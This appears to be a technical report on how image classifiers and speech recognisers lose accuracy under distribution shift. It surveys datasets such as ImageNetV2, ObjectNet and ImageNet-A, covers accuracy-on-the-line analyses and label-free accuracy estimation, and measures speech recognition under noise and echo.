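Next they estimated the loss if the two sets truly matched, by giving more weight to the more recognisable new pictures. Taking the 40 judgements at face value lowered the average loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. But 40 judgements are still a noisy measure. A standard correction for small samples lowered the estimate to 4.6 points, and a full statistical model of the noise lowered it to 3.6 ± 1.5. Even the remaining loss may partly reflect selection, because the old pictures have now passed checks by two groups of workers, years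 apart, and the new ones by only one.

The correction also weakens the case against overfitting. The slope between accuracy on the old and new test sets drops from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, no longer clearly above 1. There is still no sign that newer models lose more accuracy on the new photographs, but the data would also fit a slope slightly below 1, meaning that gains on the old test set bring slightly smaller gains on the new one.

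The classifiers still lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, but around eight of those points come from pictures that fewer people recognise as the labelled object. The 12-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of the accuracy lost just because the photographs are new, and 3.6 points is the better one.

### Household objects at unusual angles

Photographs that people post online tend to show objects the right way up and in their usual place. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid 5,982 workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app told the workers which of four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 object rotations to use, all chosen at random. To convey the rotation without showing an example, the app displayed a box with labelled faces for the worker to line the object up with. Of the 95,824 photographs, 50,000 passed checks.

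The dataset has 313 classes, of which 113 also occur in ImageNet. On those 113, six models published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% right. Newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap between the two did not noticeably narrow.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the loss to the random conditions. They ranked the conditions from best to worst within each class, then averaged over classes. The gap between best and worst was about 15 percentage points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. This method overstates the effects. Each class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room, so a class with 29% accuracy would show a gap of around 15 points between rooms by chance. The evidence that rooms matter is therefore weak, though the overall loss does not depend on this analysis.

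Retraining gives better evidence that ObjectNet's difficulty is real. On eleven other datasets, an ImageNet model's accuracy typically rose by about 37 percentage points after further training on eight pictures per class. On ObjectNet, eight pictures per class raised ResNet-152's accuracy by ten points, and 64 per class raised it only to 50%. A superficial difference, such as the look of phone photographs, should have been easier to learn.

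*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that the models should have been given only the part of each picture containing the labelled object, not the whole scene, which often had several objects in it. With the whole scene, a classifier that names the table under the teapot is marked wrong. The objection is fair, but it probably does not explain most of the loss. ObjectNet's objects are mostly centred and unobstructed, and top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses and so lets a model name other things in the scene as well, fell by the same 40 to 45 points.

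### Drawings, toys and tattoos

ImageNet's instructions excluded drawings and paintings, so such pictures are a natural test of whether a classifier can recognise an object from its shape when the usual colours and textures are missing. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced *ImageNet-R*, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, mostly from Flickr. The dataset's makers searched for terms such as "cartoon", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture" and "tattoo". They left out classes that are hard to tell apart in a rendition, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, so most mistakes on the set are glaring. *ImageNet-Sketch* covers all 1,000 classes with over 50,000 hand-drawn sketches. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) notes that the content of ImageNet-Sketch is effectively a subset of what ImageNet-R covers, so good results on both are not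 independent evidence.

The strongest cartoon style in CNS-Bench lowers accuracy by up to about 40 points, and the strongest pencil-sketch style by up to about 30. These figures are a rough guide to the loss on real renditions, which could well be harder. The CNS-Bench pictures started as ordinary scenes, whereas an artist may also exaggerate an object's proportions or reduce it to a few lines.

### ImageNet-A: pictures chosen because a model failed

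*ImageNet-A* produces by far the largest loss because it contains only photographs that two versions of ResNet-50 had misclassified, which makes the figure easy to misread. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran both versions on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded a photograph if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%, then picked clear, valid pictures from the rest by hand.

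The dragonfly pictures were chosen from 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, a limit on repeats of the same mistake reduced these to 1,452, and 80 of those were selected. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the finished set of 7,500 pictures correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes.

That drop of almost 90 points is not an estimate of performance in ordinary use, because the test kept only photographs that ResNet-50 had failed to recognise. The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs collected from the web, nearly all of them presumably because ResNet-50 recognised the insect in at least one crop.

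ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that ResNet-50 misclassifies, shows how far other models share its mistakes. If another network's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, it would still get about 90% of these pictures right. But AlexNet scored 1.8%, ResNet-152 6.1% and a transformer, DeiT-base, 28.2%. People could recognise most of the pictures, as the graduate students who built the set labelled about 90% of them correctly.

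Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and found that models often relied on the surroundings. The models predicted "hummingbird" from feeders and "shovel" from snow. They classified a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in different frames. These tendencies would also lower accuracy on ObjectNet.

### Photographs from actual use

The datasets so far were built for testing. *WILDS* (Koh et al., 2021) instead covers shifts that arise in real use, such as images from wildlife cameras at new sites and tumour slides from new hospitals. Photographs taken by blind people are another example from real use, and they are labelled with ImageNet's own labels.

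In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari used 8,900 phone pictures that blind people had sent to remote helpers to ask what was in front of them. Three workers checked each picture for 200 ImageNet categories. Many pictures show several objects, so a model's answer counted as correct if it named any of them, which is more lenient than the usual rule.

On the new photographs, 100 models each lost between 15.7 and 42.3 percentage points compared with their ImageNet accuracy. The best model, VOLO, fell from 87.0% to 57.2%. Poor picture quality explains only a small part of this drop. VOLO scored 59.7% on photographs that workers had marked as free of flaws and 51.8% on flawed ones. The true effect of quality is probably larger than this eight-point gap, because the two groups overlap: a picture was included in either group if two of five workers put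 it there. But VOLO still lost 27 points on the better photographs, and that loss must come largely from other things, such as unfamiliar framing, everyday clutter and different versions of the objects.

Across all models, accuracy was about 6 points lower on blurred pictures than on unflawed ones, 7.5 points lower on badly framed pictures and 14.6 points lower on rotated ones. It was 17.5 points lower on pictures with obscured views, but there were only 169 of these.

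This dataset can also be used to check whether gains on the artificial damage in ImageNet-C carry over to real damage. Models that scored one point higher on ImageNet-C scored only about 0.56 points higher on the flawed photographs. For blur alone, the gain was 0.42 points. A buyer who relied on ImageNet-C scores would therefore expect too much of the better models.

### The losses side by side

| Dataset | What changed | Original models | Loss in top-1 accuracy | Example |
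|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (Recht and colleagues) | New photographs, same procedure | Models up to 2018 | About 11–14 points; 3.6 on average after correction | PNASNet, 82.9% → 72.2% |
| Photographs by blind people (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari) | Photographer, purpose, framing and quality | 100 models | 15.7–42.3 points | VOLO, 87.0% → 57.2% |
| ObjectNet (Barbu and colleagues) | Random rooms, viewpoints and rotations | Six models, 2012–2018 | 40–45 points | ResNet-152, down to 29% |
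| ImageNet-A (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong | ResNet-50 | About 88 points or more, by design | ResNet-50, 90% or more → 2.17% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the datasets use different classes and the blind photographers' pictures are scored more leniently. The models all date from about 2022 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet, so their losses are weak evidence about the best systems of 2025 and 2026.

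Some of these datasets may no longer represent a shift for models trained on images from the web, such as CLIP. Cartoons, tattoos and sketches are common there, so ImageNet-R may be as close to these models' training data as the blurred images in ImageNet-C. The pictures in ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2 came from public websites, so a model may even have trained on the same files.

ObjectNet includes safeguards against its test images being used in training. Its photographs were new, its licence forbids training on them, and each image has a one-pixel red border, which testers remove just before use. Anyone with access to a training collection can search it for the border to check whether the test has leaked.

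## Can accuracy under shift be predicted?

Accuracy can be predicted for many shifts. Once researchers have tested a range of classifiers on a new kind of picture, they can usually predict another classifier's accuracy on it closely from its in-distribution accuracy. Prediction is harder when nobody has labelled any of the new pictures, and the available methods fail on some shifts where mistakes have serious consequences, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. Mathematical guarantees exist but are usually too loose to give a useful figure.

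### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a guarantee for classifiers that choose between two labels. They call the training distribution the source and the distribution where the classifier will be used the target. Their bound applies to any classifier from a given family, such as all the possible settings of one network's internal numbers:

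target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the in-distribution error rate. The divergence is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees on source inputs and how often it disagrees on target inputs. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in the family can reach. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both distributions, and training on source data alone is unlikely to work.

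The proof takes three steps. Let h be the classifier in question and h\* the best shared classifier, whose total error is λ.

1. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h\* is wrong or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h\* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By definition, they disagree on the target at most half the divergence more often than on the source.
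3. On a source input, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h\* sum to λ.

### Why the ceiling is usually too high

Finding the exact divergence is computationally intractable for most families. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and using its mistakes to estimate a simpler divergence, which is normally no larger than the one in the bound:

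estimated divergence = 2 × (1 − share of source inputs mistaken for target − share of target inputs mistaken for source)

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5%, and a second classifier mistakes 10% of source inputs for target inputs and 10% of target inputs for source inputs. The estimated divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 1.6. Adding half of that to the source error gives an upper bound on the target error of 85% plus λ, while random guessing between two labels has an error of only 50%. The bound is loose because a shift can be easy to detect but do little harm to accuracy. For example, a network could learn to detect brightened pictures, but brightness was the mildest corruption for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C.

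Estimating the divergence from a limited sample adds another term:

4 × √[(2d × ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails, and d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. With d = 1,000, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 2.7, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Large image networks generally have a VC dimension far above 1,000.

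Measuring λ also requires labelled target data, and anyone who has such data can measure the target error directly. The bound still helps explain when training on one distribution can work on another. But Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that bounds of this kind make accuracy under shift predictable only when it is close to in-distribution accuracy. They found that accuracy under shift is often much lower and still predictable.

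### Many models, one line

Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises linearly with accuracy on the old test set, and the same pattern holds for many other shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They fitted lines to the results of the 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 1.00 after rounding for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.83 for a set of 2,530 video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

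Miller and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models. Many of them used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

| Training data | New test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs collected in a similar way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
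| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after training on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10.2, the same line fitted modern networks and much older methods, such as one that gives each picture the label of the most similar training pictures. Stopping a network's training early, or training it on as little as 1% of the data, lowered accuracy both in distribution and under shift but kept the network on the line. More training data of the same kind therefore improves accuracy under shift only as much as expected from the in-distribution gain.

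### The probit scale

These lines are straight only when accuracy is plotted on a transformed scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line in percentages must eventually stop fitting. A one-point gain also means more when accuracy is high, since going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only 2% of them.

Miller and colleagues therefore converted each accuracy to its probit. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probit of 90% is the point with 90% of the area to its left, which is 1.28. The probit of 50% is 0, and the probit of 99% is 2.33. The probit is written Φ⁻¹, where Φ is the function that converts a probit back to an accuracy. Taori and colleagues used a similar conversion, the logit. The change of scale matters most when the models cover a wide range of accuracies. On ImageNetV2, a straight line fitted to the unconverted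 percentages already had an R² of 0.98.

### Deriving the line

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple mathematical model. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs labelled +1 form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud centred on a point μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. Inputs labelled −1 form an identical cloud centred on −μ.

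A linear classifier multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds the results and answers with the sign of the total. If θ is its list of weights, that total is θ·x. The answer is correct when y × (θ·x) is positive. This product follows a bell curve with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, so:

in-distribution accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ))

The shift multiplies the centre by α, pushes it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. Substituting the new centre αμ + βΔ and the new standard deviation γσ gives:

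Φ⁻¹(accuracy under shift) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The final term is small when inputs consist of many numbers, because a random direction is then almost at right angles to any fixed list of weights. With 100,000 numbers per input and β/γσ = 0.5, the term changes accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in at least 95% of cases. Without this term, the equation describes a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ, which is the same for every linear classifier.

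With a slope of 0.7, which could mean that the centres have moved 30% closer together, the line gives these results:

| In-distribution accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | Accuracy under shift | Points lost | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.90 | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

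The most accurate classifier loses the fewest points, yet its errors multiply the most, although all four lie on the same line.

The derivation shows only how a line can arise, because real pictures do not form two round clouds and image networks are not linear. It does correctly predict one exception, which is ordinary Gaussian noise. This noise varies equally in every direction, while photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, partly because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Adding the noise therefore changes the shape of the cloud as well as its size, and the derivation no longer holds. For CIFAR-10 models tested with this noise, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied in the same pattern as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

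### Effective robustness

The line gives a baseline for judging whether a model copes unusually well with a shift. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy that the line predicts

They give the example of two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under the shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points and the first loses only 5. A line with the slope of 0.7 used above would predict 72.2% for the first and 81.5% for the second, so their effective robustness would be +2.8 and −5.5 points, respectively.

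Positive effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model the better choice. Some developers make networks harder to fool by training them on pictures altered by an attacker. On a test that scores each model on its worst frame from a short stretch of video, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 networks among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. They were above the line because their accuracy on the reference frames was also low. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a training method produces in the same network, and look for methods that improve both scores.

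Few models rose above the line on new photographs, and most of the 86 designed for robustness stayed close to it. The main exceptions among accurate models had trained on far more data than ImageNet, and three groups of these models were only 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points above the line. On ImageNet-A, the line was bent instead of straight because the dataset contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and accuracy rose steeply among better models.

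### Shifts that scatter the models

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The R² between in-distribution and new-hospital accuracy was 0.40. It was still 0.39 after averaging each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs was not the main cause of the spread.

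The hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. When Miller and colleagues randomly varied the colours of the training images to imitate these differences, R² rose to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over ten runs. This suggests that much of the scatter came from differences in how much the models relied on colour. But all the models trained this way had fairly high in-distribution accuracy, so the linear trend may not hold for less accurate ones.

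The test set may also contribute to the scatter. Its 85,054 image patches from the new hospital come from only ten slides, and patches from one slide look alike, so a model that handles one slide badly can get thousands of patches wrong. Miller and colleagues simulated this with CIFAR-10 by building test sets from a few original pictures and many altered copies of each, and the models' accuracies again scattered.

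The linear relationship can also fail when images are artificially corrupted. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, in *Models Out Of Line* (2022), tested CIFAR-10 networks after removing 50% to 95% of their connections. With a standard removal method, in-distribution accuracy explained 96% of the variation in accuracy under changed brightness but only 16% under Gaussian noise. With a method that chooses before training which connections to remove, the slope under Gaussian noise was negative, so higher accuracy on clean images tended to go with lower accuracy on noisy ones.

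### When the more accurate model does worse

A negative slope can arise when a clue that helps in training is misleading on new data. Suppose that 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear over water and 95% of the land birds over land. A classifier that uses only the background scores 95% in-distribution, while one that uses only the bird might score 90%. If the new photographs reverse these proportions, the first classifier falls to 5% and the second stays at 90%. Choosing between them by in-distribution accuracy would therefore select the one that does worse on the new photographs.

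Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals in Camelyon17. They took ten copies of a network, each trained from different random starting values, and retrained only the final layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. They also trained sets of 24 final layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These layers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the reversal much more clearly.

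When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten copies together and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the reversal disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy at the new hospital. An earlier large study by Wenzel and colleagues had found the same band and reported no trade-off on any dataset. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies compare too narrow a range of models, because different network designs tend to learn similar clues. They found inverse correlations of varying strength in four of five further datasets.

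In-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17 changed only slightly for ordinarily trained models, so this evidence does not show that accurate models are generally worse under shift. It matters mainly to developers who save a network at several points in training and keep the version with the highest in-distribution accuracy. On some datasets, they will discard the version that would have done best on new data.

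Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the slope. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite photographs in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. They corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and compared three situations:

- With clean labels that the networks had learned perfectly, the two accuracies rose together.
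- With corrupted labels that the networks had memorised perfectly, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift.
- With corrupted labels but training that stopped short of memorising them, the two accuracies again rose together, though less closely.

To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the object, because the relevant ones point to the right label. Such details rarely affect its answers on other in-distribution pictures, but a shift can change many of them at once. Sanyal and colleagues proved for linear classifiers that these small effects can add up. In a simple case of their theorem, a classifier gives equal weight to k irrelevant features, and the shift moves each feature by an average of a tenth of its standard deviation towards the wrong answer. For inputs on which the classifier's original score was close to zero,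 the chance of an error is then at least:

1 − e^(−0.005k)

That is 63% for 200 irrelevant features and more than 99% for 1,000.

In the simulations, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy under shift, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. The satellite experiment used an extreme rate of label corruption, and the reversal also depended on the misleading regional clue, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often reversals occur with carefully labelled data.

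### Does the average hide reversals?

An upward trend in accuracy across a whole test set can hide a downward trend on part of it. Suppose a test set has 900 ordinary photographs and 100 of animals in unusual places. Model A gets 70% of the ordinary ones and 60% of the unusual ones right, and model B gets 80% and 40%. Model B is more accurate overall, by 76% to 69%, but is 20 points worse on the unusual photographs.

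*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets. The researchers report finding coherent groups of examples in which the usual relation between the two accuracies does not hold. The preprint describes the positive correlation as "often an artifact" of mixing different kinds of example, but the conference version softens this to "can be an artifact".

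In one application, to chest X-rays, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. Their average performance at the second hospital was still high, so they must have done very well on the remaining patients. A hospital that looked only at the average could choose a model that is worse for most of its patients.

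A search like this would find some reversals by chance in any large test set. The result is therefore most convincing when the selected examples share a recognisable feature and the reversal also appears in models not used in the search.

These findings limit the claim for accuracy on the line but don't refute it. Miller and colleagues never called the line universal, and listed Camelyon17 and Gaussian noise as exceptions in their original paper. The average is also still correct when it hides a reversal, and it is the right measure for someone who will use a model on the same mixture of pictures and cares equally about each one. It is a poor measure if the mixture changes or if failures are concentrated in one group of patients.

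Mania and Sra's explanation fits both the line and its exceptions. As Teney and colleagues summarise it, many benchmarks contain only mild shifts, and an accurate model seldom fails on a picture that a less accurate one gets right. The better model remains more accurate as long as this holds under the shift, which it doesn't if that model was better because it relied on a clue whose link to the correct label the shift reverses.

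### Estimating accuracy without labels

Fitting the line requires labelled pictures from the new distribution, which a hospital or camera operator may not have. Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs only unlabelled pictures from the new distribution and a labelled validation set from the original one. It uses the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its top label.

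1. Measure the network's accuracy on the validation set. Suppose that it labels 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 800 of those pictures exceed. Suppose that it is 0.62.
3. Run the network on the new pictures and count those with confidence above 0.62. If 650 of 1,000 exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The estimate is right as long as the new pictures still include as many wrong labels above the threshold as correct labels below it. It is too high if the shift causes more errors without lowering the network's confidence.

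Baek and colleagues proposed a different method in 2022, based on a pattern they called agreement on the line. Two networks agree on a picture if they give it the same label, right or wrong. Plotted on the probit scale for many pairs of networks, agreement under shift also tends to rise in a line with in-distribution agreement. Where accuracy follows a line too, the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. This makes it possible to estimate the accuracy line from agreement alone:

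1. Run several networks on both sets of pictures, and record how often each pair agrees. Suppose that one pair agrees on 80% of the original pictures and 70% of the new ones, and another on 90% and 80%.
2. Convert these percentages to probits and fit a line. Here the slope is 0.72 and the intercept −0.08.
3. Apply the line to each network's in-distribution accuracy. For a network at 85%, the probit is 1.04, and 0.72 × 1.04 − 0.08 is about 0.66. Converting this back gives an estimated accuracy of about 75%.

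Agreement between networks fails to predict accuracy when they make the same mistakes, because shared wrong answers also count as agreement. The method also depends on a linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data.

### How well do the estimates work?

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for estimating accuracy without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated and by actual accuracy and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

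| Test data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| ObjectNet | 0.794 | 0.973 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.669 | 0.508 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.503 | 0.197 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst-served group | 0.052 | −0.530 |

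Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if its correlation is above 0.7. By that standard, thresholded confidence worked on 19 of the 29 datasets and agreement on 20. Both did well on artificial corruption and on most of the ImageNet variants. On Camelyon17, where accuracy doesn't follow a line, the model with the highest agreement-based estimate would tend to be a bad one.

Misleading clues were again a likely cause of failure. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and the models tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. For comparison, Yu and colleagues tested methods separately on each class of a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where no such clue links a class to a style. The two methods mostly worked well there, so a small or narrow group does not by itself make them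 fail.

These correlations measure how well an estimate ranks the models, which is only part of what a user needs. An estimate that was 20 points too high for every model would still score a perfect 1. On ImageNetV2, ranking the models by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy would also have worked almost perfectly, because the models follow the line so closely. Label-free estimates are attractive mainly because they could show how far accuracy will fall on a new set of pictures, and a rank correlation within one dataset doesn't test that. Labelling even a few hundred of the new pictures gives a more dependable answer. With 400 randomly chosen pictures, the margin of error is at most about five points.

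### Word error rate

Speech researchers have comparable tools for word error rate (WER). In 2018, Ali and Renals proposed estimating WER from features of the recogniser's output, without a reference transcript. Radford and colleagues applied effective robustness to speech by comparing recognisers' WER on LibriSpeech with their WER on other datasets.

The image methods need changes before they can work on transcripts. A recogniser can attach a confidence score to each word it outputs, but a word it leaves out has no score, so counting confident words would miss deletions. Calculating the WER of one recogniser's transcript against another's measures how much they differ, but this also misses errors that both make. The probit scale covers only values between 0 and 100%, while WER can exceed 100%.

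## How does speech recognition worsen as noise and echo increase?

Speech recognisers make few extra errors when a voice is much stronger than the noise around it, but errors increase quickly as the two become closer in strength. In two recent sets of measurements, the added errors roughly doubled with every 5 dB drop in the signal-to-noise ratio from 20 dB to 0 dB. Large current systems tolerate more noise. Echo raises the error rate of most of them by only a few percentage points on English sentences read aloud, but by more on spontaneous conversation.

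### What happens to the sound

Noise adds energy to the frequency bands a recogniser uses. It first hides the quietest parts of speech, mostly consonants such as "f" and "th", while the louder vowels stay audible at higher noise levels.

Reverberation is sound that reflects off the walls, floor and ceiling and reaches the microphone slightly later than the direct sound. The reflections of one speech sound overlap the next, so a loud vowel can cover the consonant after it. Engineers describe a room by its reverberation time, the time sound takes to fade by 60 dB after its source stops.

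Noise and echo both interfere more with speech as the speaker moves away from the microphone. Each doubling of the distance weakens the direct sound by about 6 dB, while the reflections and background noise stay at roughly the same level. Moving from one metre away to four therefore lowers the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by about 12 dB, even if the person speaks just as loudly.

Traditional telephone calls sample sound 8,000 times a second, half the usual rate for recognisers, so they cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz. Much of the energy that distinguishes "s" from "f" lies above that limit. Clipping occurs when speech is too loud for the recording equipment, which cuts off the peaks of the sound wave. The flattened peaks add frequencies that were not in the voice. A program can estimate a steady hum from the pauses in speech, but it cannot estimate clipping this way because the distortion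 is present only while the person is speaking.

### Why babble is harder than steady noise

A hiss or hum changes little over time, so a network can learn to ignore it. Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, is harder to ignore because it changes as fast as the speaker's voice and occupies the same frequencies. It also contains fragments of words, which a recogniser may transcribe.

Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, tested about 40 recognisers on clips from online videos, 315 with background noise and 145 with background music. The median word error rate (WER) was about four times as high with noise (20.45%) as with music (4.84%). Even the ten best systems had WERs of 12.46% to 19.51% with noise, compared with 2.63% to 3.96% with music. One model, CrisperWhisper, had a WER of 57.20% with noise and 7.33% with music.

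Ayllon and colleagues, who work at Hume AI, a company that sells voice software, attribute the gap to babble. But their noise clips also include traffic, and they do not report matching the loudness of the noise to that of the music. Music in online videos often plays softly under a narrator, so part of the gap may be due to a difference in SNR. The clips also differ in speakers and wording. The result shows that a single score for "background sound" can mislead a buyer, but it does not isolate the effect of babble.

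Steady noise can also be worse than varying noise. White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it can cover faint high-pitched consonants that café noise of the same total power leaves audible. Katkov, Liotta and Vietti (2026), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions*, therefore measured how much of the speech remained locally audible under white, office, café and traffic noise. This helps to show whether a recogniser failed because the noise had hidden the words, much as human scores do for badly damaged pictures. Larger models generally performed better in their tests, which covered English, Italian and German.

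### Whisper's noise test of 2022

Radford and colleagues added white noise and pub noise to LibriSpeech's test-clean recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models. Twelve of these were trained on LibriSpeech, and the other two, from NVIDIA, were trained on a mixture that included it. At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 40 dB, where the speech has 10,000 times the power of the noise, many of the 14 made fewer errors than Whisper. As the noise increased, their errors rose faster than Whisper's, and all 14 did worse than Whisper once the SNR of the pub noise fell below 10 dB.

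Unlike Whisper, the other models had trained on LibriSpeech's training portion, so the test material was more familiar to them. Their lead with little background noise is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on other quiet recordings. The test also shows that a ranking made on clean speech can reverse in noise, as the ranking of image classifiers did under generated weather.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found such a reversal with newer systems, though instead of WER it measured how accurately they judged whether a spoken sentence was positive or negative. It compared Gemini, which takes in speech directly, with a system that transcribes speech using Whisper and passes the text to a language model. Gemini was 2.0 points more accurate on clean speech. With babble at 0 dB, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, while the Whisper-based system lost 2.6 points and finished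 5.6 points ahead.

### Speech Robust Bench

The nearest counterpart to ImageNet-C for speech comes from Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*. They assembled 114 test conditions by damaging clean audiobooks and TED talks and by adding real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. Most kinds of artificial damage come in four severities. According to the table of settings, noise goes from an SNR of 30 dB to 20, 10 and 0 dB, and the simulated rooms have average reverberation times of 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds. (The main text gives 10 to 40 dB for background noise, which would make the test considerably easier.)

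Following the example of ImageNet-C, Shah and colleagues adjust for the difficulty of each condition, here by dividing the added WER by an estimate of how much quality the recording has lost:

normalised degradation = (WER on damaged speech − WER on clean speech) / estimated loss of quality

The estimate comes from programs that predict how listeners would rate a recording. Echo from simulated rooms scores 50.3, 63.1, 68.3 and 68.0 at the four severities, so the estimated quality hardly changes between the last two. One collection of background noise goes from 22.4 at severity 1 to 92.2 at severity 4, a much bigger increase than for echo.

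| Model | WER on clean speech | Background noise | White noise | Echo and rooms | Meetings and parties, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 40.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 48.3 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 2.7 | 15.3 | 45.7 |
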